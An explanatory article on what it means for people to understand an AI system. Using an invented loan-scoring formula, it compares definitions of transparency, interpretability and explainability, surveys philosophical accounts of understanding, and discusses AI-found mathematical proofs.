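# What it takes for people to understand an AI system

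## What there is to understand in an AI system, and who needs to

An AI system is comprehensible if the people who deal with it can come to understand it, and explainable if it can come with explanations that give them this understanding. Both are matters of degree and depend on who is trying to understand the system and what they want to know. Computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers study the subject, mostly under the name explainable AI, or XAI. It matters in practice wherever software is used in decisions about loans, jobs, insurance or prison sentences, and wherever people act on advice they cannot easily check.

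Nearly every current AI system is built around a model, a mathematical function that computes an output from an input. The function contains adjustable numbers called weights. In the simplest kind of training, a computer runs the model on examples with known answers, measures how far the outputs are from those answers, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. After training, the weights usually stay fixed while people use the model.

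### A loan model small enough to read

Take an invented lender that scores loan applicants by a formula with three inputs:

score = income − 0.5 × debt − 6 × missed payments

Income and debt are in thousands, and missed payments are a count. The lender approves anyone who scores 25 or more. The one exception is that the formula leaves out debt when income is above 60.

The weights here are 1, −0.5 and −6. Suppose that training on the records of past borrowers produced them, so that high scores go with loans that people repaid. Managers chose the cut-off of 25 themselves, based on how many bad loans they were willing to accept.

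Maria has an income of 40, a debt of 20 and two missed payments. Her score is 40 − 10 − 12 = 18, 7 short of the 25 she needs, so the lender refuses her. If she had owed nothing, she would have scored 28 and got the loan. With one missed payment instead of two, she would have scored 24 and still been refused.

### Why a neural network is harder

Anyone who can do the arithmetic can read this model, because each weight applies to a named quantity. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, says that decision makers who rely on a simple model such as logistic regression (a weighted sum like the lender's, converted into a probability) can understand it, persuade the executives who must approve it, and justify its results to shareholders and regulators. They lose this ability with deep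 neural networks.

A neural network is made of layers of weighted sums like the one in the loan formula. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, in a common design replaces any negative result with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. If the lender replaced its formula with a modest network that had the same three inputs, two layers of 100 units and one output, the network would have 10,601 weights, counting the constants. If the lender sent Maria all of them, she would find, say, 0.0317, the factor by which one unit in the first layer feeds one unit in the second. Training gave neither unit a label, and neither has to correspond to debt, income or anything else she has a word for. What that number contributes to her score depends on whether both units are above zero for her inputs, which depends on hundreds of other numbers.

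A list of ten thousand written rules would exhaust a reader too, but a reader can understand a rule such as "refuse anyone with more than three missed payments" by itself and check it against the lender's policy or the law. Nobody can do this with a single weight such as 0.0317, and the large networks behind today's chat assistants have billions of weights. Opacity, the lack of access to or understanding of how a system produces its outputs, can therefore remain even after complete disclosure.

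Those assistants run on language models, which differ from the loan model in how they work as well as in size. The loan model is a classifier, which sorts each case into one of a few classes, here approve or refuse. A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a one-page answer takes several hundred runs. Because the input and output can be any text, nobody could tabulate the system's behaviour as they could the lender's, and the same question can get different answers on different days. There is also no single task to measure it on, since the same weights are used to summarise a contract and to write a poem.

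There is more to understand in an agent, which is a language model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools. The text it generates can start a search, open a file or send a message, and the results become part of its next input. A lending agent might fetch Maria's bank statements, query a credit bureau, work out a score and email her the refusal. If the refusal was a mistake, the fault could be in the model's weights or just as easily in a search that returned the file of another person named Maria. Anyone who wants to understand the outcome needs a record of the agent's steps, instructions and permissions.

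Researchers were already working on how people can understand AI systems in the 1970s and 1980s, when the leading form of AI was the expert system, a program built from if-then rules that its developers had written by hand. MYCIN, a research prototype for diagnosing blood infections, could display which of its rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Mueller and colleagues say that researchers of that generation generally aimed to put a program's internal goals and strategies into words. By the 1990s researchers were trying to extract readable rules from neural networks, which had none. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, spread in the 2010s, when the public was worried about bias in sentencing and credit scoring. DARPA set up its explainable AI (XAI) programme, and in Europe lawyers and computer scientists debated a "right to an explanation". Chat assistants have since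 brought back explanations in words, which they give on request about nearly anything. But MYCIN displayed rules it had applied, whereas an assistant's account of its own answer is more generated text, which may or may not match what produced the answer.

### One output, general behaviour, workings, origins

"Understanding the loan model" can mean at least four things, and a person can have one without the others.

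Maria's refusal is a single output. Understanding it means knowing that she fell 7 points short, and that her missed payments took off 12 points and her debt 10. Researchers call this a local explanation. A global explanation describes how the system behaves over all the inputs it might receive. Maria could understand her own case perfectly and still be wrong about her brother, who earns 70, owes 100 and has never missed a payment. Reasoning from her own letter, she would give him 70 − 50 = 20 and expect a refusal. But the system ignores debt when income is above 60, which she could not have learned from her own case, so he scores 70 and gets the loan. Global knowledge can also fail to settle a local question. An auditor who knows the formula cannot say why the lender refused Maria without the figures it held on her, one of which may be wrong.

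Knowing what a system does is different from knowing how it works inside. The loan model's formula describes both, so the difference is easy to miss. The lender could instead have calculated the score for every possible combination of inputs in advance and stored the scores in a table. Every applicant would get the same result, but the system would look up the score rather than calculate it. The difference is large for neural networks. Someone who has used a chat assistant every day for a year may predict its habits well without knowing anything about its layers, and an engineer who knows the architecture may be no better than anyone else at predicting its next answer.

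Understanding the system also includes understanding its purpose and training. Perhaps debt stops counting above 60 because the records showed that high earners repay whatever they owe, or perhaps because a manager wanted wealthy customers. The formula is identical in both cases, so examining it can't reveal the reason. The records were also shaped by the lender's earlier decisions. They cover only people it gave loans to, so they don't show how the people it turned away would have repaid.

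These differences matter when someone complains that a decision is inexplicable, because the complaint can have several causes. Mueller and colleagues cite a list of these by the computer scientist Ed Felten. The algorithm may be secret, or it may be open but too complex for a layperson. It may use information in a rationally defensible way and still reach decisions that are unreasonable or discriminatory. Or people may see how it works and want to know how it fits with a legal or moral code. Once the lender has shown Maria the formula, secrecy and complexity are no longer the problem. She may still ask the people who built and approved the model why one missed payment should weigh as much as 12,000 of debt.

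### The people concerned

People need to understand different things about an AI system depending on what they have to do. Mueller and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologists Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo in which the learner's goals determined what counted as a good explanation. Even the people who deal with a single loan model have very different goals.

Maria, the person the decision is about, has one case, little time and probably no technical training. She wants to know whether the lender had her figures right, what counted against her, and whether she could do anything about it. The loan officer, who uses the output, sees hundreds of cases and has to notice the ones where the score is misleading, for instance when an applicant missed two payments while in hospital. To do that, the officer must be able to predict the model to some extent. According to research on teamwork,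 which Mueller and colleagues apply to AI, team members must be able to predict one another and any machine on the team.

An auditor, whether from a regulator or the lender's own staff, looks for patterns, such as whether the model is harsher on some groups than on others. The exception at 60 would interest an auditor because it spares only well-paid people with large debts. Developers need to understand the model's inner workings so they can find and repair faults. Most members of the public will never apply to this lender, but they have a say, through elections and legislators, in whether lenders may use such models at all. They need to know what the model is for, how often it errs and who answers for it. Material that suits one of these groups may not suit another. The developer's code would not help Maria, and the lender could not publish her figures without exposing her finances.

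### The product and its producer

Understanding what a system has produced is different from understanding the system. An example from mathematics shows this difference unusually clearly, because people can examine the product on its own.

The invariant subspace problem concerns linear operators, rules that move the points of a space in a regular way. An invariant subspace is a part of the space, such as a line or plane through the origin, whose points stay within it when the operator moves them. In a finite-dimensional space over the complex numbers, an invariant line always exists. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded operator on Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional space most like ordinary geometry, has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. On 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its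 model Claude, which proves that the answer is no. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, recounts how the paper builds an operator as the limit of simpler ones on ever larger finite-dimensional spaces, then derives a contradiction from the assumption that it has such a subspace.

People can follow this argument. Go Check Yourself notes in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed it, and that the mathematician Cătălin Badea has written a step-by-step walkthrough. For the audit, the site also rebuilt the version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if each step follows from earlier ones, and ran it through three separate checking programs. People still had to check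 that the Lean statement was the one mathematicians had in mind, because no program confirms this. The auditors did so by unfolding the statement's definitions and comparing it with the intended one.

None of this required knowing how the model found the proof. Some of the history is public. On 5 November, while working on the proof, an internal research model read a construction by OpenAI for a related and more modest problem, and it obtained the proof on 14 November. *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not disclose which model it was. These facts do not show what computations led from the borrowed construction to the new one, or whether the model would manage the next problem. For an earlier result, on the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic published more, including detailed transcripts and Claude's own explanation of how it reached the result.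 This is useful evidence about the model, but the model also produced the explanation, so its accuracy needs checking too.

People can also be sure that a product is correct without understanding it. In July 2026 mathematicians learned of a counterexample, found with Anthropic's model Fable, to the Jacobian conjecture, which held that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be reversed. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) gives the map in three lines. Anyone can check by hand that it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to the same place, so it cannot be reversed. Yet for the map to meet the conjecture's conditions, 1,329 coefficients have to vanish, and a general polynomial of that degree has only 120 to adjust. Tao writes that in this form the construction looks like "a massive miracle", and a geometric explanation came only afterwards. In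 *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), Akhil Mathew, the mathematician credited with suggesting the problem, says that one can check the result but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". His colleague Kevin Buzzard sets a higher standard in the same article, saying that to understand something is to be able to regenerate it yourself from the idea. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) argues that a lack of understanding is also a practical problem, because people without it cannot work out what they need to ask.

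A proof contains the grounds for its conclusion, but Maria can't tell from the number 18 alone whether it is right. To judge it, she has to know something about the formula, the data or the lender's aims. Many outputs of AI systems fall between these cases. A programmer can run the code an agent wrote and see whether it works, and a traveller can look up the train time an assistant gave. A patient usually has no such way to check a diagnosis from a chat assistant, and has to ask how far to trust the system that produced it.

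## Comprehensible, transparent, interpretable, explainable

When Maria can't see why the lender refused her, people who write about AI might say the lender's model isn't comprehensible, transparent, interpretable or explainable, but they use these four words in conflicting ways. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the term ill-defined. Because of this confusion, a law requiring lenders to use "transparent" models could be read as obliging them to publish their code or as forbidding them to use neural networks.

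### Simulating a model and understanding its parts

Lipton distinguishes three kinds of model transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The loan formula is easily simulatable, since Maria's score takes two multiplications and two subtractions. A model is decomposable if every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, the weight −6 means that an applicant loses six points for each missed payment. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a plain weighted sum will settle on a single solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks. Lipton notes that humans have none of these forms of transparency.

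Even a decomposable model can mislead people who read it correctly, if they take its weights as facts about the world. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. If people in these groups get vaccinated more often and fall ill more easily, a model without those inputs can make the vaccine look harmful.

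Later authors kept Lipton's terms but changed what they cover. Lipton used "algorithmic transparency" to refer to the training. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), it means that a person can understand the procedure the model follows to get from an input to an output. The paper's example is a model that finds the most similar past case and gives the new case the same label. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses the term in much the same way.

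*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) makes a different change by arranging the three notions as levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's notions don't nest like this. Anyone can work through a formula with inputs x1, x2 and x3 in a minute, but x2's weight has no intuitive explanation if nobody knows what that input measures. The formula is then simulatable but not decomposable by Lipton's definitions, which the nested scheme doesn't allow.

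### Comprehensible and opaque at once

Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, define "comprehensible" so that a system can be both comprehensible and opaque. They call a system opaque if its user cannot see how it gets from inputs to outputs, either because the owner keeps this secret or because inspecting it gives no insight. A system is interpretable if the user can see, study and understand its mathematics. It is comprehensible if its answer comes with symbols, usually words or pictures, that help the user relate the input to the output. For example, an image classifier might answer "factory" and list the objects it detected in the picture. The user then has to work out how the objects relate to the answer.

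Doran and colleagues compare this to a doctor, who tells a patient what the tests indicated but can take another doctor through the technical steps from symptoms to diagnosis. They think comprehensibility comes in degrees and varies with the user. But their definition has a gap, because it doesn't require the symbols to reflect what the system did. If the lender used a neural network and sent Maria a letter that mentioned her debt and missed payments, the system would count as comprehensible even if the network had relied on something else. Doran and colleagues do see a related danger, that different users will construct different explanations from the same symbols, so they reserve the term "truly explainable" for systems that produce the whole line of reasoning themselves.

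### Defining the words through understanding

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, the philosopher Fleisher (2022) finds three uses of "transparent". Some authors use it for any system that is not opaque, some only for models that people can read directly, and others, perhaps most, for systems whose code and development are open to the public. He proposes to define this and the related terms through understanding. A model is interpretable, or equivalently transparent, for a stakeholder who can understand it to a sufficient degree. It is explainable to a stakeholder if it comes with an explanation method whose output puts the stakeholder in a position to understand why the system made its decision. Fleisher then uses these definitions to defend simplified explanations of black boxes.

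Under the proposal, anyone who calls a model interpretable has to say for whom. But it makes two of the words synonyms, so people need a new word to say that a lender has published its code. Its definition of "explainable" also covers only local explanations, so it leaves out an auditor's question about how the loan model treats high earners in general.

Standards bodies have defined these terms differently. In an October 2021 draft, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) grouped transparency, explainability and interpretability under how people perceive AI systems. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the agency is now revising, says that transparency can answer what happened, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what this means to the user. Maria learns what happened from the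 refusal and her score of 18, and she learns how the decision was reached from the formula. To understand why, she would have to know that the lender takes missed payments as a sign that she may not repay.

ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a joint specification from two international standards organisations, does not distinguish explainability from interpretability in this way. It defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". The industry association ITI (2022) had asked only that a system express the important factors in a way "humans" can understand, and did not specify an audience.

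Even two ISO/IEC documents from the same autumn define transparency differently. TS 6254 requires that appropriate information be "communicated" to the relevant stakeholders, while ISO/IEC (2025) 12792, the standard on transparency, requires only that it be made available. A workshop run by the AI Standards Hub had sent the drafters a definition that also required the information to be faithful and understandable, but neither published definition includes those words.

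### Kinds of opacity and their remedies

Some of this disagreement arises because people can fail to understand a system for unrelated reasons. Fleisher adopts three that Jenna Burrell identified in 2016. Two of them, secrecy and a lack of technical skill, are much like complaints on Felten's list. The third is the scale and nature of machine learning, which keeps even the developers from understanding the system. Burrell attributes this problem to a mismatch between optimisation over very many variables and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Fleisher adds that the problem might remain after much successful research. If engineers found out what every unit in a network responds to, many units would probably turn out to respond to combinations of features that make no sense to people.

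*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency that a system can lack even when nothing is kept secret and the people studying it are skilled. Functional transparency is knowledge of the rule that a program follows, for instance that the loan model ignores debt when income is above 60. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the rule. The scoring program might contain the exception, or another program might set the debt to zero beforehand, and a developer looking for a fault has to know which. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in one run of the program, with particular data on a particular machine.

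A person can have any of the three without the others. Suppose Maria's recorded debt of 20 included 14 for a car loan she had already paid off. With her true debt of 6, she would have scored 40 − 3 − 12 = 25 and got the loan. Studying the formula or the code would not reveal the error, because both are working as intended. Hardware can cause similar errors. Creel describes telescopes carried by balloons, in which cosmic rays flip bits and corrupt the data.

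A remedy for one kind of opacity can be useless against another:

| Obstacle | What helps | What does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secrecy | Publication, or access for an auditor who keeps the details confidential | A simpler model that stays secret |
| Lack of technical skill | Teaching, a plain-language description, someone who can answer questions | More code |
| Scale and nature of machine learning | A smaller model, or a sound summary of what the large one does | Publishing the weights |
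| Unknown code structure | A map of the program's parts and how they interact | The formula alone |
| Unknown run | The input data, logs and hardware records for that occasion | The formula and the code |

Publication also has limits as a remedy for secrecy. ISO/IEC 12792 says that releasing source code is not appropriate when it includes proprietary code.

### Why comprehensibility is a relation

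Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that authors treat opacity sometimes as a property of AI systems and sometimes as the situation of the people trying to know something about them. There is a fairly short argument for bringing in the people:

1. A system is comprehensible if someone can come to understand it.
2. Whether someone can do so depends on who they are. An accountant will follow the loan formula at once, and a child of eight will not.
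3. It depends on the materials. An applicant who gets nothing from the lender's code may be able to work out her own score from a one-page description.
4. It depends on the time. An auditor who cannot master a long set of rules in an afternoon may manage it in a month.
5. In all of these comparisons, the system stays exactly the same.
6. So the system alone cannot settle whether it is comprehensible. Comprehensibility is a relation between a system, a group of people, some materials and an amount of time.

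Premises 2 to 4 are hard to deny, so a better objection to the conclusion is that comprehensibility is like fragility. A glass breaks only when something hits it, but we still call fragility a property of the glass, not a relation between the glass and whatever hits it. This works for glasses because people roughly agree on what an ordinary knock is. There is no ordinary reader of AI systems. The developer and Maria differ so much that neither could learn what to expect from a claim about "people" in general.

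Even when nobody can understand a system, its opacity depends on people and on the materials and time they have. This answers another objection, that such opacity seems to be a fact about the system alone. Creel points out that checking certain programs line by line would take a person longer than a lifetime. That limit applies to everyone, but a good map of the program's parts could remove it without any change to the program.

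Several definitions already include part of the relation. Lipton's refers to "reasonable" time, and ISO/IEC's refers to a given audience. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whom Creel discusses, defines a process as opaque to a particular person at a particular time when that person does not know everything relevant about it. The computer scientist Stephen Muggleton and his colleagues quantified comprehensibility by measuring how well people apply a program after studying it.

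### The case for models that are readable by design

Advocates of inherently interpretable models, which people are supposed to be able to read directly, focus more on the system. One advocate, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers can make a model readable in its domain by limiting its form. They might allow only a handful of rules, or require that an extra missed payment never raise a credit score. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* gives other examples, including a cap on the depth of decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) and a method that searches for the smallest tree that can do the task. Developers can check limits like these without consulting readers.

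Rudin also objects to how researchers "explain" a black box, which is usually by building a second, simpler model that copies most of its behaviour. If the copy were perfect, nobody would need the black box, and if it is imperfect, it is wrong about some cases. Rudin adds that developers often gain nothing by using a black box, because in many uses a simple model is about as accurate as a neural network. Fleisher accepts that this is a strong reason to prefer the simple model where the two are about equally accurate, but he reports that many developers see a real advantage for neural networks in tasks such as image recognition and translation. Developers of chat assistants do not yet have this choice, because nobody has built a short rule list that can hold a conversation.

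Lipton replies that no type of model is interpretable by nature. A formula with enough variables, a long enough rule list or a deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) are similarly wary in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, writing that decision trees "supposedly" lead to inherently interpretable models. They add that extracting a tree from a black box while keeping it both simple and accurate is still an open problem.

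Rudin could answer that a sprawling tree breaks the limits she has in mind, but how strict those limits should be depends on the reader. Seven rules may suit a loan officer and still be too many for an applicant who has ten minutes and does not know what "revolving credit" means. The phrase "readable in its domain" already refers to people who know the domain. The ISO/IEC definition of intrinsic interpretability, holding the decision process "in an intelligible way", also depends on the reader. A note adds that people must be able to understand the information, not just access it.

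So limiting a model's form makes the model easier to understand, probably for most groups at once, which is a good reason to follow Rudin's advice on loans and sentencing. But any particular group may still not understand the result, so someone has to check with the people concerned.

### Four hard cases

A list of ten thousand written rules for granting loans is decomposable, but *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* would not count it as simulatable, because nobody could work out its decisions by thought alone. Lipton's answer is less definite because he allows for two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for one output. If Maria's case matches rule 40 and the program stops there, an officer could quickly trace her refusal. Creel objects to treating this as transparency of the model, because following one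 easy path reveals little about the rest. An auditor who spent a minute on each rule would need about 167 hours, or four working weeks, and would still have to find out how the rules interact. The list may be comprehensible to that auditor, given search software and a month to spare, but it isn't comprehensible to Maria, who has one evening.

A linear formula over five hundred unnamed variables is almost the opposite case. It has algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense, and a person with a calculator, at twenty seconds per variable, could compute a score in just under three hours. But they would learn only things like the fact that variable 212 had a large weight. Doran and colleagues say that users can interpret a regression model by comparing its weights, but this is little use when the variables are unnamed. A list of their names would make the comparison much more useful without changing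 the formula.

The loan model can be written as four lines of code. An applicant who cannot program would not understand them, though two sentences of plain English would explain the model to them. The program is simulatable by Lipton's definition if "a person" means at least one person. By Fleisher's definition, it is interpretable for the programmer but not for the applicant. Whether it meets the ISO/IEC definitions of transparency depends on whether code is "appropriate" information for an applicant, which whoever applies the definitions must decide.

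Published source code that nobody reads is transparent in the most common sense of the word, and also under NIST's definition, which counts information that is merely available. TS 6254 is stricter because it requires communication, and publishing code that nobody opens communicates hardly anything. The system is still comprehensible to competent people if they could understand the code in a reasonable time, even if nobody has done so yet. In *Seeing without knowing* (2016), Ananny and Crawford warn that being able to see a system is not the same as being able to know how it works and govern it. Regular use of a program does not guarantee that anyone has examined it, either. Creel gives the example of CLASS and CAMB, two standard software packages that cosmologists used for the same kind of calculation. Cosmologists did not know about errors in the code until scientists on the Dark Energy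 Survey compared the packages' results.

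## What understanding consists in

Fleisher and ISO/IEC define their terms by what people can understand or comprehend, which leaves open what understanding is. Suppose Maria gets a letter that reads "We refused your application because of your debt and your missed payments." She now knows something new, but it is less clear whether she understands the refusal any better. Philosophers disagree about what she would need for that.

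### Knowing that, understanding why, understanding the whole

Maria can know that the lender refused her just by reading the first line of the letter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) notes that people can know isolated facts like this while knowing very little about anything connected with them.

Understanding why the lender refused Maria takes more than naming the cause. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez quotes an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt. A student is asked why global warming happens and correctly answers that it is because of the increase of CO2 in the atmosphere. She knows the cause, but in de Regt's view she doesn't understand the warming until she grasps how CO2 produces it, which requires a model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect. Maria is in a similar position after reading her letter. She can cite her debt and missed payments,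 but she doesn't know whether she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment. Once she learns the weights and how far short she fell, she can work out that she wouldn't have.

Philosophers use the term objectual understanding for understanding a whole subject or system, such as the New York subway. Jonathan Kvanvig describes it as grasping the explanatory and other connections within a large body of information. Someone with objectual understanding of the loan model knows how its inputs, weights, cut-off and exception at 60 work together, and would get both Maria's case and her brother's right.

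Philosophers dispute how the two kinds of understanding are related. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, follows Stephen Grimm in treating understanding why as objectual understanding on a local scale, so nobody can understand a model's decision without understanding something of the model. Khalifa (2013), in *Is understanding explanatory or objectual?*, tries to reduce objectual understanding to understanding why, while Baumberger, in *Types of understanding*, argues that neither reduces to the other. Maria's case supports part of Páez's view. She can't answer what-if questions about her refusal without knowing the weights, which belong to the whole model. But she can answer them without knowing about the exception at 60, and she also needs her own recorded figures, which aren't part of the model.

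People can also easily confuse understanding a system with understanding an explanation of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle. A map of Midtown Manhattan is normally a vehicle for understanding how the streets are laid out. If the lender sent Maria an inaccurate bar chart of what had counted against her, she might read every bar correctly and still be wrong about the model. Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, argues that the primary object of understanding is the actual causal relationships in the world, not statements about them.

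### What grasping adds to knowing

The word "grasp" recurs in these accounts. In *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, Grimm (2005) complained that what grasping involves is "usually left to the imagination". He and others have since explained more specifically what it involves.

Alison Hills, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, describes grasping as a kind of cognitive control. A person might accept on someone else's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, without seeing clearly how the two claims are connected. To understand why it is right, the person must be able to use that connection, for instance to draw further inferences. The abilities Hills associates with understanding why include following an explanation, putting it in one's own words and drawing conclusions about similar cases.

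Grimm compares understanding to grasping a moving map of variables joined by arrows. Someone who grasps the map can change the value of one variable and follow what happens to the others. If Maria grasps the loan formula, she can see that her score would rise to 30 if she had no missed payments. She can also see which changes would have no effect, such as moving to a better neighbourhood, because no arrow runs from her address to her score.

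Kvanvig, too, holds that understanding involves seeing how one belief is connected with others. DePaul and Grimm, discussing his account, add that the connection must actually exist. De Regt argued that a feeling of insight is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. His argument helped make understanding respectable again among philosophers of science, many of whom had dismissed it as merely psychological.

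Some philosophers think the idea of grasping adds little. On a view that goes back to Aristotle, to understand why something happened is simply to know its cause. Emily Sullivan argues that ordinary knowledge takes abilities too. To know that a traffic light is red, I must be able to notice when it isn't. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial". Sullivan and Khalifa deny that understanding is a different kind of thing from knowledge, but not that people who understand have these abilities. Grimm himself defends the Aristotelian view, provided that people know the causal relationship itself and not just a sentence about it. So the dispute makes little difference to Maria, who needs the same abilities whether understanding is a special state or a rich sort of knowledge.

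### Six clusters of abilities

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, build a scheme for AI systems on these abilities. They collected the abilities that philosophers, psychologists, education researchers and computer scientists have associated with understanding, and sorted them into six clusters:

| Ability | What the person can do | With the loan model |
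| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising | Take in what a piece of information refers to | Maria reads 18 as a score below the cut-off, not as a percentage |
| Assessing | Judge correctly when an output or some other aspect of the system is inadequate, or too likely to be | Maria sees that a score based on a debt she has already paid off must be wrong |
| Predicting | Anticipate, at least roughly, what the system will do | The loan officer expects approval for an income of 50, a debt of 30 and no missed payments |
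| Intervening | Act on the input or the system to reach a goal | Maria pays off 14 of her debt, which raises her score to 25 |
| Explaining | Say what caused an output, or how the system's parts work together | The officer tells Maria how many points her debt and her missed payments each cost her |
| Designing | Specify the parts of a system and how they must work together to meet set requirements | A developer writes a new formula that keeps bad loans low without the exception at 60 |

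One example is a system that ranks job applicants by their résumés and test results, which a hiring manager uses to decide whom to interview. To follow the system's advice, the manager only has to recognise that the 10 beside April's name is her rank. A consultant who has seen many of these rankings might predict that April will do well at this company. April can change her own application by including information she knows to be influential, but usually only developers can change the system. If the system is a decision tree, anyone who points to April's education has partly explained her rank. A complete explanation would cover every branch and how the branches interact, and a person who could give it would have a design for the system.

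Speith and colleagues draw the clusters as a pyramid, with recognising at the bottom, designing at the top, and intervening and explaining side by side. They stress that this order is only a tendency. For example, people can assess an output they could never have predicted, such as an image classifier labelling a person as a gorilla. Someone who knows nothing about hiring may be able to explain how the system reached a ranking but not judge whether it was appropriate. People can learn to predict outputs from inputs just by watching, but intervening usually takes some knowledge of what depends on what, because they have to work back from a desired output to the change that would produce it.

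Designing, the top ability, is a very high standard. Speith and colleagues say that training a deep neural network doesn't count as designing it, because the people who train it never specify how it works. By this standard, nobody has that ability for today's chat assistants, not even the companies that built them.

The paper's central claim is that the ability a person needs depends on what the understanding is for, so explanations shouldn't always aim for the top of the pyramid. If April wants to know whether the system treated her unfairly, she has to be able to assess what led to her rejection, particularly whether attributes such as her sex played a part. Sam, an outside auditor, has to be able to assess statistics about how the system treats whole groups and predict that it will keep treating them fairly. If the system turns out to be unfair, assessing and predicting won't make it fairer,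 so a developer has to be able to intervene on it.

Whether someone achieves their purpose may also depend on another person's abilities. Speith and colleagues draw on the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's account of what people need to stand up for themselves against institutions. To find her way through the rules, April must be able to predict whether she will get an interview and, after a rejection, work out what to change before the next round. She must also be able to hold someone to account, which requires her to assess the decision and may require the hiring manager to be able to explain to her why the criteria are good.

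### Comprehension, enabledness and success

Speith and colleagues count explaining as one ability among others. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, distinguish comprehension, which is knowledge that people can state, from enabledness, which is knowing how to do or decide something. Both range from shallow to deep. Native speakers of English use "I am reading" and "I read" correctly without being able to say why, so their enabledness is deep and their comprehension shallow. A learner who knows the grammar but can't produce the right form in conversation has the opposite combination. People with a good deal of both have what Buschmeier and colleagues call agency, the capacity to act flexibly on what they know.

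They don't think the two can be completely separated. People get better at a task by learning how it works, and they learn how it works partly by trying things out. Comprehension also shows only when people use it, even if only to answer a question. The division therefore conflicts less with the six abilities than it first seems to, but it draws attention to a gap that is common in schools and probably in offices too.

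Their example for AI is a bank loan. A client knows how to ask a system why it decided one way and not another, but knows nothing about lending. The bank's system rejects her request, and she asks how the result would change with a different income, amount or term. She finds that small changes to several inputs may affect the decision more than a large change to one, and she gets better at predicting it. Maria could make a similar discovery. She would still be refused if she only had one fewer missed payment or only had 2 less debt, but with both changes she would score 40 − 9 − 6 = 25 and be approved.

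Páez is more sceptical about this kind of learning. In his view, people who adjust the inputs and watch the outputs generalise from very weak evidence, and learn how to change the result without learning why it changes. The loan model supports part of his view. If the system displayed scores, Maria could work out all three weights with four queries, one for her actual figures and one for a change in each input. But she would miss the exception unless she happened to try an income above 60. With a neural network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others, so a pattern she found near her own figures might hold nowhere else.

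Páez holds that people understand a system when they can identify its parts and how these depend on each other well enough to use that knowledge successfully. They can show this by reasoning about what would have happened in other circumstances, building a simplified model of the system, repairing it, profiting from it or even gaming it. Following de Regt, he says the standard for understanding varies with context. In the seventeenth century, for example, people found mechanics intelligible only if bodies acted on each other by contact, but after Newton they accepted action at a distance.

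Using a system successfully is evidence of understanding it only when the success depends on knowing how the system behaves or works. A loan officer who always follows a model's recommendations may make the lender a lot of money without understanding the model, as long as the model is good.

### The argument for abilities

The accounts of Hills, de Regt, Speith and Páez support an argument that runs roughly as follows:

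1. A person who understands the loan model can do things that a person who has only memorised true sentences about it cannot, such as work out a new case.
2. More memorised sentences don't remove this difference. However many cases someone has learned by heart, there can be another that requires an inference.
3. A feeling of understanding doesn't explain the difference either, because people can have the feeling and still fail with the new case.
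4. When we judge whether other people understand something, we go by what they can do. If their performance conflicts with what they report about their thoughts, we trust the performance.
5. People need to understand AI systems so that they can contest decisions, supervise systems or repair them, and all of these take abilities.
6. So, at least for these purposes, to understand some aspect of an AI system is to have the relevant abilities with regard to it.

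Premise 2 is open to the lookup-table objection, and premise 4 may show only that abilities are good evidence of understanding. Speith and colleagues accept a modest version of the conclusion, as a useful way to think about understanding in AI research and not a definition of what it ultimately is. They give four reasons for it: several disciplines already work with abilities, a list of abilities can cover the different needs of different people, experimenters can test for abilities, and abilities show how an explanation could contribute to something like fairness.

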